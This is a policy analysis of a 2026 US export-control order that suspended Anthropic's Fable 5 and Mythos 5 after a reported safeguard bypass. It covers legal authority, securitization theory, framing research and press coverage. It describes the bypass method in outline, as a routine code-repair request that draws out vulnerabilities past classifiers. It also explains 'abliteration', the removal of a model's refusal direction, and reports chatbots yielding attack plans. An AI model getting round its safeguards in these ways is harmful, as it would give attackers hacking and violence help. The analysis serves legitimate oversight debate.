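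The letter's signers also disagree with Anthropic about how unusual Mythos-class models are. They say the models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that Amazon's technique did not reach those abilities. If the signers are right, even a complete bypass of Fable 5 would have added little to what attackers already had. Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5, if true, would mean that its safeguards matter a great deal and that officials were right to ask hard questions about them.

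Some critics of the order accepted that regulation can be legitimate. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states may regulate companies. Senator Warner, whose disclosure about Mythos had given one of the better reasons for caution, told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting such models may sometimes be warranted. He criticised this one for lacking a transparent process and questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had motivated it. Sacks denies that the earlier disputes influenced it.

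Precaution is a reasonable argument for a short pause to check the report, but a much weaker one for keeping the model offline for eighteen days. Anthropic had said on the first night that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and government testers could probably have checked that over a weekend. Once other models had been shown to find the same flaws, the order protected the public only from whatever else the technique might do, and officials have published no sign that it did anything else.

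The system card that Anthropic published at launch disclosed AISI's partial jailbreak of Fable 5, which sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task. This result seems more worrying than getting known flaws repaired. It was public on June 9, but no official is known to have asked for a recall because of it.

### Scoring the finding twice

The draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July can show where the two sides disagreed. Neither side publicly graded the finding on it. The scale is also not neutral, because Anthropic wrote it after the dispute, with partners that included Amazon. The scores below are illustrative and assume that each axis runs from 0 to 4. The second column scores all four axes, although a real grader would stop at the first zero.

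| Axis | If Anthropic's account is right | If the officials' account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models do the same without a bypass | 4: the technique opens up the hacking ability of Mythos |
| Breadth | 1: it gets routine repairs to flawed code | 3: it works on whatever code an attacker supplies |
| Ease of weaponization | 2: a plain request, then several manual steps | 2: the same |
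| Discoverability | 4: programmers make such requests every day | 4: the same |
| Result | Informational, because grading stops at zero gain | 13 out of 16 |

The two accounts agree on how easy the technique is to use and to find. Anthropic's preferred argument, that the bypass amounts to asking for code to be fixed, raises the discoverability score. Amazon's report was private on June 11, which might have lowered the score for a more unusual technique, but such an ordinary request was hardly a secret. Moussouris's public description removed any doubt that others could find it.

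Nearly all the difference comes from the capability gain score. Changing only that score in Anthropic's column, from 0 to 4, gives a total of 11. Even a gain of 1 would give 8, half the maximum, instead of an informational finding. Moussouris's claim that nobody can meaningfully fix the behaviour would then count against Anthropic, because the draft lists the lack of a quick remedy as a reason to raise the level.

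An experiment could settle most of this. Testers would collect code containing flaws that Mythos 5 finds but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 miss, then ask Fable 5, with its original safeguards, to repair it. If the classifiers intervened or Fable 5 missed the flaws, the gain would be close to zero and Anthropic's grade would stand. If Fable 5 repaired most of the flaws, its repairs would also have shown the user where they were, and the officials' concern would have been valid. Anthropic, Amazon and the government's testing centre, CAISI, all had the access needed to run this test, but none has announced a result.

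A high score on that test would not settle the argument. Defenders most need help with the hardest flaws, and a programmer who asks Fable 5 to repair a file wants it to catch them. Moussouris would then argue that Anthropic should allow such repairs for everyone, and the government would argue that it should allow them only for vetted users.

### What remains unpublished

On June 18 four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for much of the missing evidence. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains twelve questions. The members asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision, and the names of the agencies and contractors that helped prepare them. They asked whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether the department had tested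 others against the same standard. They also asked when officials first contacted the company, whether they had requested a voluntary pause, and what would have to happen for the department to lift the order. They requested answers by June 26.

Amazon's report and the NSA's review do not appear to have been published. Two days before the House letter, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS, in a segment by Sy and Hudgins, that little had come out about what had so alarmed officials. Anthropic later gave more detail, but readers still have to rely on the company's description. The other companies that called the White House have not said publicly what they found, or whether they tested Fable 5 independently or passed on Amazon's result. Five separate discoveries, unlike five repetitions of one report, would be strong evidence that the technique was easy to find.

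CAISI's test results are available only in Anthropic's one-sentence summary, which is positive about both the original and patched safeguards. If CAISI's researchers did consider the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, it would help to know when they reached that view and whether anyone consulted them before Lutnick sent his letter.

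## How national-security wording changes what officials do

An official told Anthropic on June 12 that the Fable 5 jailbreak was a "national security threat", and that wording had legal consequences. If officials had called the jailbreak a product defect, they would probably have had no power to take the model off sale that evening. Political scientists have studied this effect, which they call securitization, since the 1990s.

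### Securitization theory

In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something. Saying "I promise", for example, makes a promise. Wæver argued that an official who calls a problem a security matter similarly claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

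Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They placed public issues on a range, from those the state ignores, through those it handles by ordinary politics, with debates, budgets and laws, to those that are securitized. An issue is securitized when people accept it as a threat to the survival of something they value and therefore tolerate measures outside normal procedure. An official who calls something an existential threat is making a "securitizing move", which succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it.

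Suppose the hypothetical school's chatbot leaks an exam answer. Normally the staff would discuss a fix at their next meeting. But if the head teacher says the same leak threatens the school's survival, and the governors agree, she can switch the chatbot off that night and skip the meeting.

Securitization theory applies to real threats as well as imagined ones. Even so, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally saw securitization as a failure of ordinary politics and preferred to return issues to it. Rita Floyd has criticised that preference, arguing that securitization can be morally right if the threat is real and the response is proportionate.

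Other critics have focused on the audience. Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that the original theory gave too little weight to what an audience already believes and the circumstances in which it listens. Paul Roe (2008) studied Britain's decision to invade Iraq and found two audiences with different roles. The public could give or withhold moral support, but only Parliament could give formal approval. Didier Bigo, who studies migration, thinks the theory gives too much weight to dramatic speeches and too little to the daily routines of police and security agencies. Lene Hansen pointed out in 2000 that it leaves out people who cannot safely speak about the threats they face.

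The June 2026 order supports the criticism about audiences. Many security specialists rejected the label, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *The Fable Fiasco* that flaws needing patches are a fact of software engineering, "not a national security crisis". The order took effect anyway, because officials only had to fit a jailbreak to the wording of an existing rule and did not have to persuade anybody that evening. Congress had accepted the general threat years before. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it told the president to control Americans' activities connected with foreign military intelligence services, among other things. The Commerce Department added rules to do so in January 2021, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) explains. This is consistent with the 1998 book, according to which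 states facing a persistent threat build the response into their institutions and stop arguing for it each time.

### An export-control letter to one company

A company usually checks published lists of goods and destinations to learn whether it needs an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, often before it published a broader rule.

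Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he gave this risk as his reason. Officials talked publicly about a jailbreak, but export-control law has no category for jailbreaks, so the letter had to describe the danger as diversion to a foreign military.

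That description led to an order that restricted users by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone can bypass a classifier. If Anthropic had been able to keep Fable 5 running for Americans, an American ransomware gang could have kept using it without violating the order. Anthropic's own foreign engineers could not use it. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but his letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

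Lawyers have questioned the order's scope. The rule concerns named countries, but the order covered every foreign national anywhere, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Officials could answer that a ban limited to China would not work, because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily pose as a customer in Canada. That is a sensible practical argument, but it would also justify a worldwide ban on almost anything sold online.

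The other doubt is whether using a model through the internet counts as an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares Fable with ordinary programs. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not an export under this rule, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A Fable user gets even less, since the model's files never leave the server.

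The government's best reply is that some of the models' answers may themselves count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks an answer that helped someone build a cyberattack tool might qualify. But the letter named the models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help to build. Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on its face three days after the order, before Bloomberg had published the letter. Now that the letter is available, the legal basis looks weaker as applied to ordinary users, though it is probably sound for employees who can access the model's files.

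### Evidence, notice and appeal

"Unacceptable risk" is a low and vague standard. The text of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule does not define the phrase or require officials to show the company any evidence. A company that wants to continue exporting can apply for a licence, but BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial.

Lutnick also cited a section of the 2018 act on emerging technologies. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which fits the letter well. But in the version on govinfo, those controls apply to technologies that the government has identified through a process with a public comment period, and nobody had held a comment period for Fable 5. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asked on what basis the department had skipped that process. The wording does not clearly support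 using interim controls before the process finishes, though officials might argue that this is their purpose.

An "is informed" letter takes effect on receipt. Under a neighbouring rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), officials may give notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report that Lutnick's letter raised the possibility of prosecution for ignoring it.

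Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, a company has 45 days to appeal in writing to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. He may grant or refuse an informal hearing, is not bound by the usual rules of evidence, and must decide within "a reasonable time". The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it, and his decision is final. An appeal would have been especially awkward in this case because Anthropic would have been asking the Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, to overrule his own boss, Lutnick, who had signed the letter.

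Export-control decisions are hard to challenge in court. Congress exempted them from the general statute under which people challenge federal agencies, including its sections on judicial review, according to the text on FindLaw. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made both arguments in a suit filed on June 23. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As a result, no judge decided whether the order was lawful, and the government can use the same theory again.

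### Secret evidence and different decision-makers

Courts can examine classified evidence, but the government may submit it to the judge without showing it to the other side. A company in Anthropic's position might have to argue that a jailbreak is minor without knowing what the judge has read about it.

Secrecy also affects people outside the dispute. Other developers cannot tell which findings would bring them a similar letter. Customers have to obey, or at least work around, an order they have not seen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace every internal tool that might pass a request to either model and to identify which foreign employees could reach it. The letter became public on June 16 only because Bloomberg obtained it.

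The label also changed which agencies took part in the decision. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application alongside Commerce. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not require this review and that the letter in this case had not gone through it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged elsewhere in the department and mentioned CAISI.

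His answer leaves it unclear who judged the jailbreak. Anthropic later said that CAISI had a favourable view of Fable 5's original safeguards. If CAISI already held that view when the order was issued, the jailbreak was a poor reason for the order, however dangerous the underlying model was. A review by several departments might have exposed the problem before the letter went out.

### What "emergency" means at CISA

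The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues orders called emergency directives. A federal statute allows it to do so only when a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident poses a substantial threat to a civilian agency's information security. CISA must state its reasons and the directive's duration, and it must use the least intrusive means for the shortest practicable period.

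In its emergency directive on the Log4Shell software flaw, CISA told officials what the danger was, what to do about it and by when. It issued the order, Emergency Directive 22-02, on December 17, 2021, about a week after the flaw became public. Agencies had until 5 p.m. on December 23 to find affected systems that accepted data from the internet, and then to update them, apply another protection or disconnect them. They had until December 28 to report what they had found.

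| | CISA emergency directive | The June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Federal civilian agencies | One private company |
| Trigger | A substantial threat to an agency's information security | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| Reasons given | Published, usually with technical details | A general risk, with no details of the jailbreak |
| What the recipient must do | Listed steps with deadlines | Stop all foreign access at once, or get a licence |
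| How it ends | Stated duration, or CISA closes it | When Commerce chooses |

The comparison is a little unfair to Commerce. CISA tells other federal agencies how to run their own computers, so it rarely needs to hide its reasons from them or worry that they will resist. Its directives can also outlast the emergency. In January 2026 it retired ten at once, including one from January 2019. Still, it is odd that a federal agency ordered to update its software gets clearer reasons and instructions than a company ordered to withdraw its main product.

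### The 2013 controls on "intrusion software"

Governments had tried before to control exports of hacking tools, and their wording covered people they had not meant to restrict. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each country controls under its own law. In December 2013, the members added items connected with "intrusion software" to the lists, mainly because they were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

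They defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then either to extract data or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. This definition fits spyware, but it also fits the exploits that researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. The members tried to avoid this problem by controlling only the systems that create or deliver intrusion software and the technology for developing it, not the software itself. But "technology" in export law includes information, so a researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to report a flaw to a German software company if the report explained in detail how to exploit it.

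BIS published a draft US rule in May 2015 and received more than 250 comments, many of them hostile. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal uncertainty. Katie Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that renegotiated the controls, writes in the Luta Security post on Fable 5 that the wording had inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. BIS dropped its draft, and in December 2017 the members exempted both activities. The United States put a revised rule into force in March 2022.

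Moussouris sees the Fable 5 order as the same mistake. It was worse in one respect, because the objections in June 2026 came after the model had gone offline. BIS had published its 2015 draft before it had legal effect, so researchers could explain the problem in time. But Commerce reversed itself in eighteen days, while the Wassenaar members took four years to agree on a correction.

The 2017 remedy would be hard to copy for language models. It exempts people according to their purpose, which works fairly well for exporters because they are identifiable firms that risk prosecution if they lie. An anonymous user who falsely tells Fable 5 that he is repairing his own code risks very little. An exemption for defenders would need identity checks like those for Mythos, which would again leave out many small organisations.

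### The case for using the label

Speed is the most obvious advantage. The letter worked within a few hours, while Congress could not have passed a law that quickly and ordinary rulemaking takes months. Just Security concludes that Commerce may have only one-off private letters to use unless the government accepts broader safety regulation of AI. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration. It is both because it avoids the comment periods and reviews that slow other instruments.

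Officials may also know things they cannot safely publish. If the NSA had learned that a foreign service was looking for a way past Fable 5's classifiers, it could have lost its source by explaining how it knew. Publishing a working jailbreak to justify an order would let anyone use it. These are good reasons to keep some evidence from the public, but weaker reasons to keep it from the company that has to write the patch.

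The strongest argument for a shutdown is that some harm cannot be reversed, but its strength depends on how likely that harm is. Suppose that a shutdown costs users $10 million a day, while leaving a dangerous jailbreak open would cost $1 billion a day. The shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is dangerous exceeds 1%. On the first evening, with a warning from one of Anthropic's largest investors, officials could reasonably have put the chance above 1%. Once testers find that much weaker models give the same answers, the chance may drop well below 1%, and the shutdown then costs more than it saves.

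An order justified in this way should have an end date. For example, a letter could lapse after a week unless officials showed an independent reviewer why it should continue. Officials would keep almost all the benefit of acting quickly and could still rely on classified evidence.

### Procedures for the next jailbreak

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a different approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) asks agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities.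 The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is only consulted.

The order does not mention jailbreaks. Its tests measure what a model can do, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are identical by that measure because they differ only in their safeguards. The order does set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. This would help with flaws that a jailbroken model finds, but the clearinghouse is not designed to receive reports of jailbreaks.

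Officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for publication, and that developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

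Taking part in the order's pathway does not seem to be really optional, which makes the secrecy matter more. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the pathway. A developer can decline, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic. On June 26, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called this a short-term step.

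Anthropic made four commitments when Fable 5 returned. It will give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to the safeguards, which the executive order does not cover. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publishing them, and join the clearinghouse. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. Early access to safeguards is the most useful of these, because officials who have already tested a classifier can judge a bypass much faster. The promise to notify is looser, because Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant and has set no deadline beyond acting "quickly".

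A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would be stricter. It would give leading developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). For the most serious incidents, the department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress. A severe jailbreak would presumably count. A companion proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to throttle or shut down a model in a catastrophe. Anthropic had already shown that it could do this in an evening, so for hosted models it is harder to settle who may give the order and on what evidence.

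CNAS, which has the most detailed proposal, wants CAISI and the NSA to grade every reported jailbreak through a permanent process that includes testing it on other companies' models. Officials would then choose a response to match the grade. The mildest would be a patch, stronger ones would be wider changes to the safeguards or identity checks for users, and the strongest would be withdrawing the model. Officials could also protect likely targets, for example by helping hospitals secure their systems if a jailbreak had made attacks on them easier. They would meet developers monthly to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

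If this process had existed in June, the comparison with other models could have come before the letter, which is reason enough to adopt it. But the proposal has gaps. CNAS would have the two agencies authorise public disclosure, which could delay warnings to users of other vulnerable models, and the NSA sometimes has its own reasons to keep an attack method secret. CNAS also sets no deadlines and provides no appeal for a developer that disputes a grade. It accepts that the process would only inform the government's decisions, so a Commerce secretary could still send the letter despite a reassuring assessment.

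## How alarming wording affects the public

Calling the Fable 5 jailbreak a national security threat gave officials legal powers. The label's effect on the public is harder to measure, because people who saw it also learned that a government order had taken a model offline, and either could have worried them. Researchers use framing experiments to separate the effect of wording from the effect of events.

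### Framing experiments

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group the same facts in different words, and compare their judgements. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the wording.

Suppose the hypothetical school's chatbot gives away one exam answer. The school writes to half the parents that "a pupil found a way to get one answer" and to the other half that "the exam system has suffered a security breach", then asks them all whether to postpone the exams. The difference between the two groups' answers is the effect of the wording. If the second letter also said that hackers had attacked other schools, the comparison would be spoiled because the groups would have read different facts.

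No published experiment seems to have tested how the word "jailbreak" affects the public. Most of the closest studies gave each group different content, so their results can't be attributed to wording alone.

One exception is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which tested human-like descriptions of AI. In the study, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read about how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made almost no difference to their views on matters such as losing control of AI, jobs and safety testing. The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

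Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The statistical evidence for the first change was overwhelming, so it almost certainly happened, but it may have been small. However, the researchers compared these readers with their own earlier answers, not with another group. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, which may explain part of that change.

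Alarming headlines have had a modest effect in larger experiments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Because the control group read nothing, the experiments cannot show whether the wording or the subject caused the alarm.

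*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test of messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and human extinction had the least. A warning that a jailbreak could help somebody attack a school might therefore alarm more people than the phrase "national security threat", though this is a guess.

According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, people who understood AI less were more susceptible to negative framing. This is a concern with jailbreaks because few newspaper readers could define the term.

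Reassurance can also change opinions. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, a positive account of AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*).

These studies suggest that changing one word in one article would have little effect. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repetition could have a larger effect. Simon Willison, commenting on Luta Security's account of the Amazon report, complained that non-technical decision-makers had been hearing for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous. Words may also influence what institutions work on without changing average opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), another review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave this possibility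 open.

### The words used about Fable 5

Nobody has surveyed readers about the main words in the Fable 5 dispute, so the middle column below is informed guesswork.

| Word | What a lay reader may infer | What was true of the June finding |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Someone has permanently freed the whole model | A reworded request got help with one kind of task, and the model did not change |
| Bypass | Someone has got round one barrier | This was accurate, but the word gives no idea of what lay behind the barrier |
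| Vulnerability | The model has a hole that attackers can use | The vulnerabilities were flaws in the code that the model examined |
| National security threat | Officials know of an attack or a plot | Officials feared foreign misuse but published no evidence of any |
| Recall | The product is defective and has hurt people | Anthropic switched off access on its servers, and neither side reported any injury |
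| Misunderstanding | Officials got a fact wrong and will soon correct it | The two sides disagreed about severity, and Fable 5 stayed offline for eighteen days |

"Jailbreak" and "bypass" mean the same thing to specialists, but people in the dispute used them as if one were worse. Amodei argued in calls with officials that the bypass did not amount to a "jailbreak" that would let people use the model without its guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting. He had a fair point about scale, but that night Anthropic treated the words as synonyms, calling the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

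The word "vulnerability" caused the clearest error. *U.S. Orders Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Eastman, 2026), an article on the blog Legal Insurrection, has a summary that makes Anthropic appear to describe minor software vulnerabilities "in the model". Anthropic had written that the technique identified vulnerabilities, and they were in the code that researchers gave the model. The added phrase wrongly suggests that the AI system itself was flawed.

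The Russian security site SecurityLab made a subtler error. The summary of its article *Тысячи часов проверок не помогли. Власти США заставили Anthropic отключить Fable 5* (Antipov, 2026) describes the grounds for the order as a vulnerability that competitors also have. A reader would probably conclude that rival models had the same gap in their safeguards. Anthropic's main point was that other models would find the same flaws without anyone having to bypass a safeguard. The summary isn't entirely false, though, because Anthropic had also written that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some jailbreaks.

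Anthropic also used loaded wording. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which sounds like the recall of a popular car. Fable 5 had launched only three days earlier, so the figure was presumably the number of people who could use it rather than the number who had. The order barred only foreigners, although Anthropic had no practical way to comply without cutting off everyone.

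Critics of the order also appealed to national security. Moussouris hoped that talks would restore the models "for the sake of national security" and, after Fable 5 returned, compared its strict safeguards to giving China extra penalty shots. CyberScoop reported that the specialists' open letter used the slogan "Free Fable", which likens a commercial product to a political prisoner.

### The June headlines

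Only one of ten headlines about the shutdown, from outlets including Bloomberg, Fortune and AFP, mentioned a jailbreak. The sample is too small to represent all the coverage, but someone who read only the other nine would have learned that the US government had restricted an AI model, not what anyone had made the model do. For many people, the order itself was probably the alarming news, however the jailbreak was described.

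The exception was CNET's headline for Reed (2026), *Anthropic Pulls Claude Fable and Mythos AI Models After Feds Claim Jailbreak*. "Claim" suggests a dispute over whether the jailbreak happened, but Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about how much it mattered. A reader who commented on a repost of the article seemed to think jailbreaking was a feature of the program, and expected the restriction to end once somebody had patched the "jailbreak ability".

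Several outlets blurred what the company and the government had each done. The headline of *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* (2026), on the Philippine news site Inquirer, described an order to shut the models down "globally", though the article correctly explained that the order covered foreign nationals. The phrase "US foreigner ban" in Deutsche Welle's *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) could be mistaken for an immigration measure. But the full headline of Dawn's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 models after US order* (2026), which ended "limiting foreign access", was accurate about both the company and the government.

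The news agency AFP's *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026) put "national security" in quotation marks, and so did the British broadcaster LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Journalists use these marks to attribute a claim, but many readers take them as a sign of doubt. The phrase can therefore frighten some readers and lead others to suspect that national security is a pretext.

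Antipov's headline, roughly translated as "Thousands of hours of checks did not help", implies that the pre-release testing failed. But the testers had reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak, and the June finding did not contradict them. The Washington Examiner made a more basic mistake, writing that Amazon had found a way to jailbreak Mythos 5. The safeguards were Fable 5's, and the error could easily lead readers to think that somebody had broken into the restricted model.

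Reassuring news can also mislead the public. When the models returned, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the new classifier blocked the technique behind the order "in over 99% of cases". That was correct, but a hurried reader might think Fable 5 now stopped 99% of all jailbreaks.

### The April briefing in Congress

On April 22, 2026, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre on terrorism and technology let members of the House of Representatives try AI models that everyone called "jailbroken". The models were "abliterated", which means that somebody had altered the models themselves to remove their ability to refuse. They were not jailbroken in the sense that Fable 5 was.

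*House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico article reprinted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, describes what members saw. When users in the centre's research asked for a plan to attack the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary, an ordinary model refused, but an abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. At the briefing, committee chairman Andrew Garbarino asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Another member reported that models without safeguards had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

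*The Threat Congress Just Saw Isn't New* (Bluhm, 2026), published on the website of HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, explains the method. Refusal corresponds to a particular direction in a model's internal numbers, and removing that direction removes the refusals. As with retraining, the change is permanent and carries over to every copy of the model.

Using the wrong name matters because the problems have different remedies. A law that forced OpenAI to patch jailbreaks faster would do nothing about what the members saw. To address that, the members would have to consider the release of open-weight models, the companies that host them, or protection for likely targets. The demonstration was also mildly good news about commercial products, since the ordinary model refused.

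Press coverage mostly repeated the confusion between jailbreak prompts and altered models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) described jailbroken models as ones that people had "manipulated to bypass" their safeguards, which could mean either. Control Plane's *The DHS Introduces House Members to Jailbroken AI* (2026), a newsletter, went straight from the briefing to Pliny the Liberator's prompts and warned that guardrails on a future Mythos release would not matter once somebody had jailbroken it. That would be true if people could download Mythos and alter it, but on a hosted service a jailbreak still has to get past the classifiers every time.

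The newsletter described the danger more carefully, noting that a helpful chatbot doesn't supply materials or assemble a bomb. The underlying concern was still reasonable. Representative Andy Ogles was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf", which is true regardless of what they are called.

Members told reporters that the briefing made regulating AI feel more urgent to them, but at least one was already worried. A month before the briefing, Representative August Pfluger, who called the demonstration "very scary", had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to study extremists' use of AI. The committee had passed his bill on the subject the previous autumn.

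In November, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans. For anyone concerned with these commercial products, this is more worrying than the April demonstration, because nobody had removed their safeguards. If the investigators had to disguise their requests, they found jailbreaks; otherwise, they found a gap in the safeguards, which should be easier for developers to close.

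### What the polls can show

Americans were wary of AI before either event. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a survey of 1,741 registered voters in February 2026. Seventy percent expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 43% expected the change to be negative and 25% expected it to be positive.

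The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters taken on June 10 and 11, just before the order. Support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on the question. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support, while "national-security testing" of the most capable models had the least, at 59%.

Support was 12 points lower when the question mentioned "national security", but the wording may not be the reason, because the questions described different policies and the pollsters did not randomly assign people to one wording or the other. The party results are slightly more suggestive of a wording effect. Safety testing had 72% support among both Democrats and Republicans, while national-security testing had 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. The phrase may appeal more to one party, especially when that party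 runs the government, but only a randomised test could confirm this.

Both polls came before the June order, so neither can show how it affected public opinion. Pollsters would need to ask the same question again, and even then they might miss the effect. The June survey had a margin of error of 4.2 points, so the difference between two such surveys would have a margin of about six points. Any larger shift could have come from other AI news in the same weeks.

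### Alarm and false reassurance

The most visible harm from alarming wording is overreaction, as when defenders lost access to Fable 5 for eighteen days. Alarming wording also causes fatigue, which develops more slowly. Suppose an agency hears of 100 jailbreaks a year, two of them serious, and issues an emergency warning about each. People will find that 98 of the warnings did not matter and will probably ignore the two that did. If the agency warned only about the ten jailbreaks graded most severe, and these included the two serious ones, one warning in five would matter.

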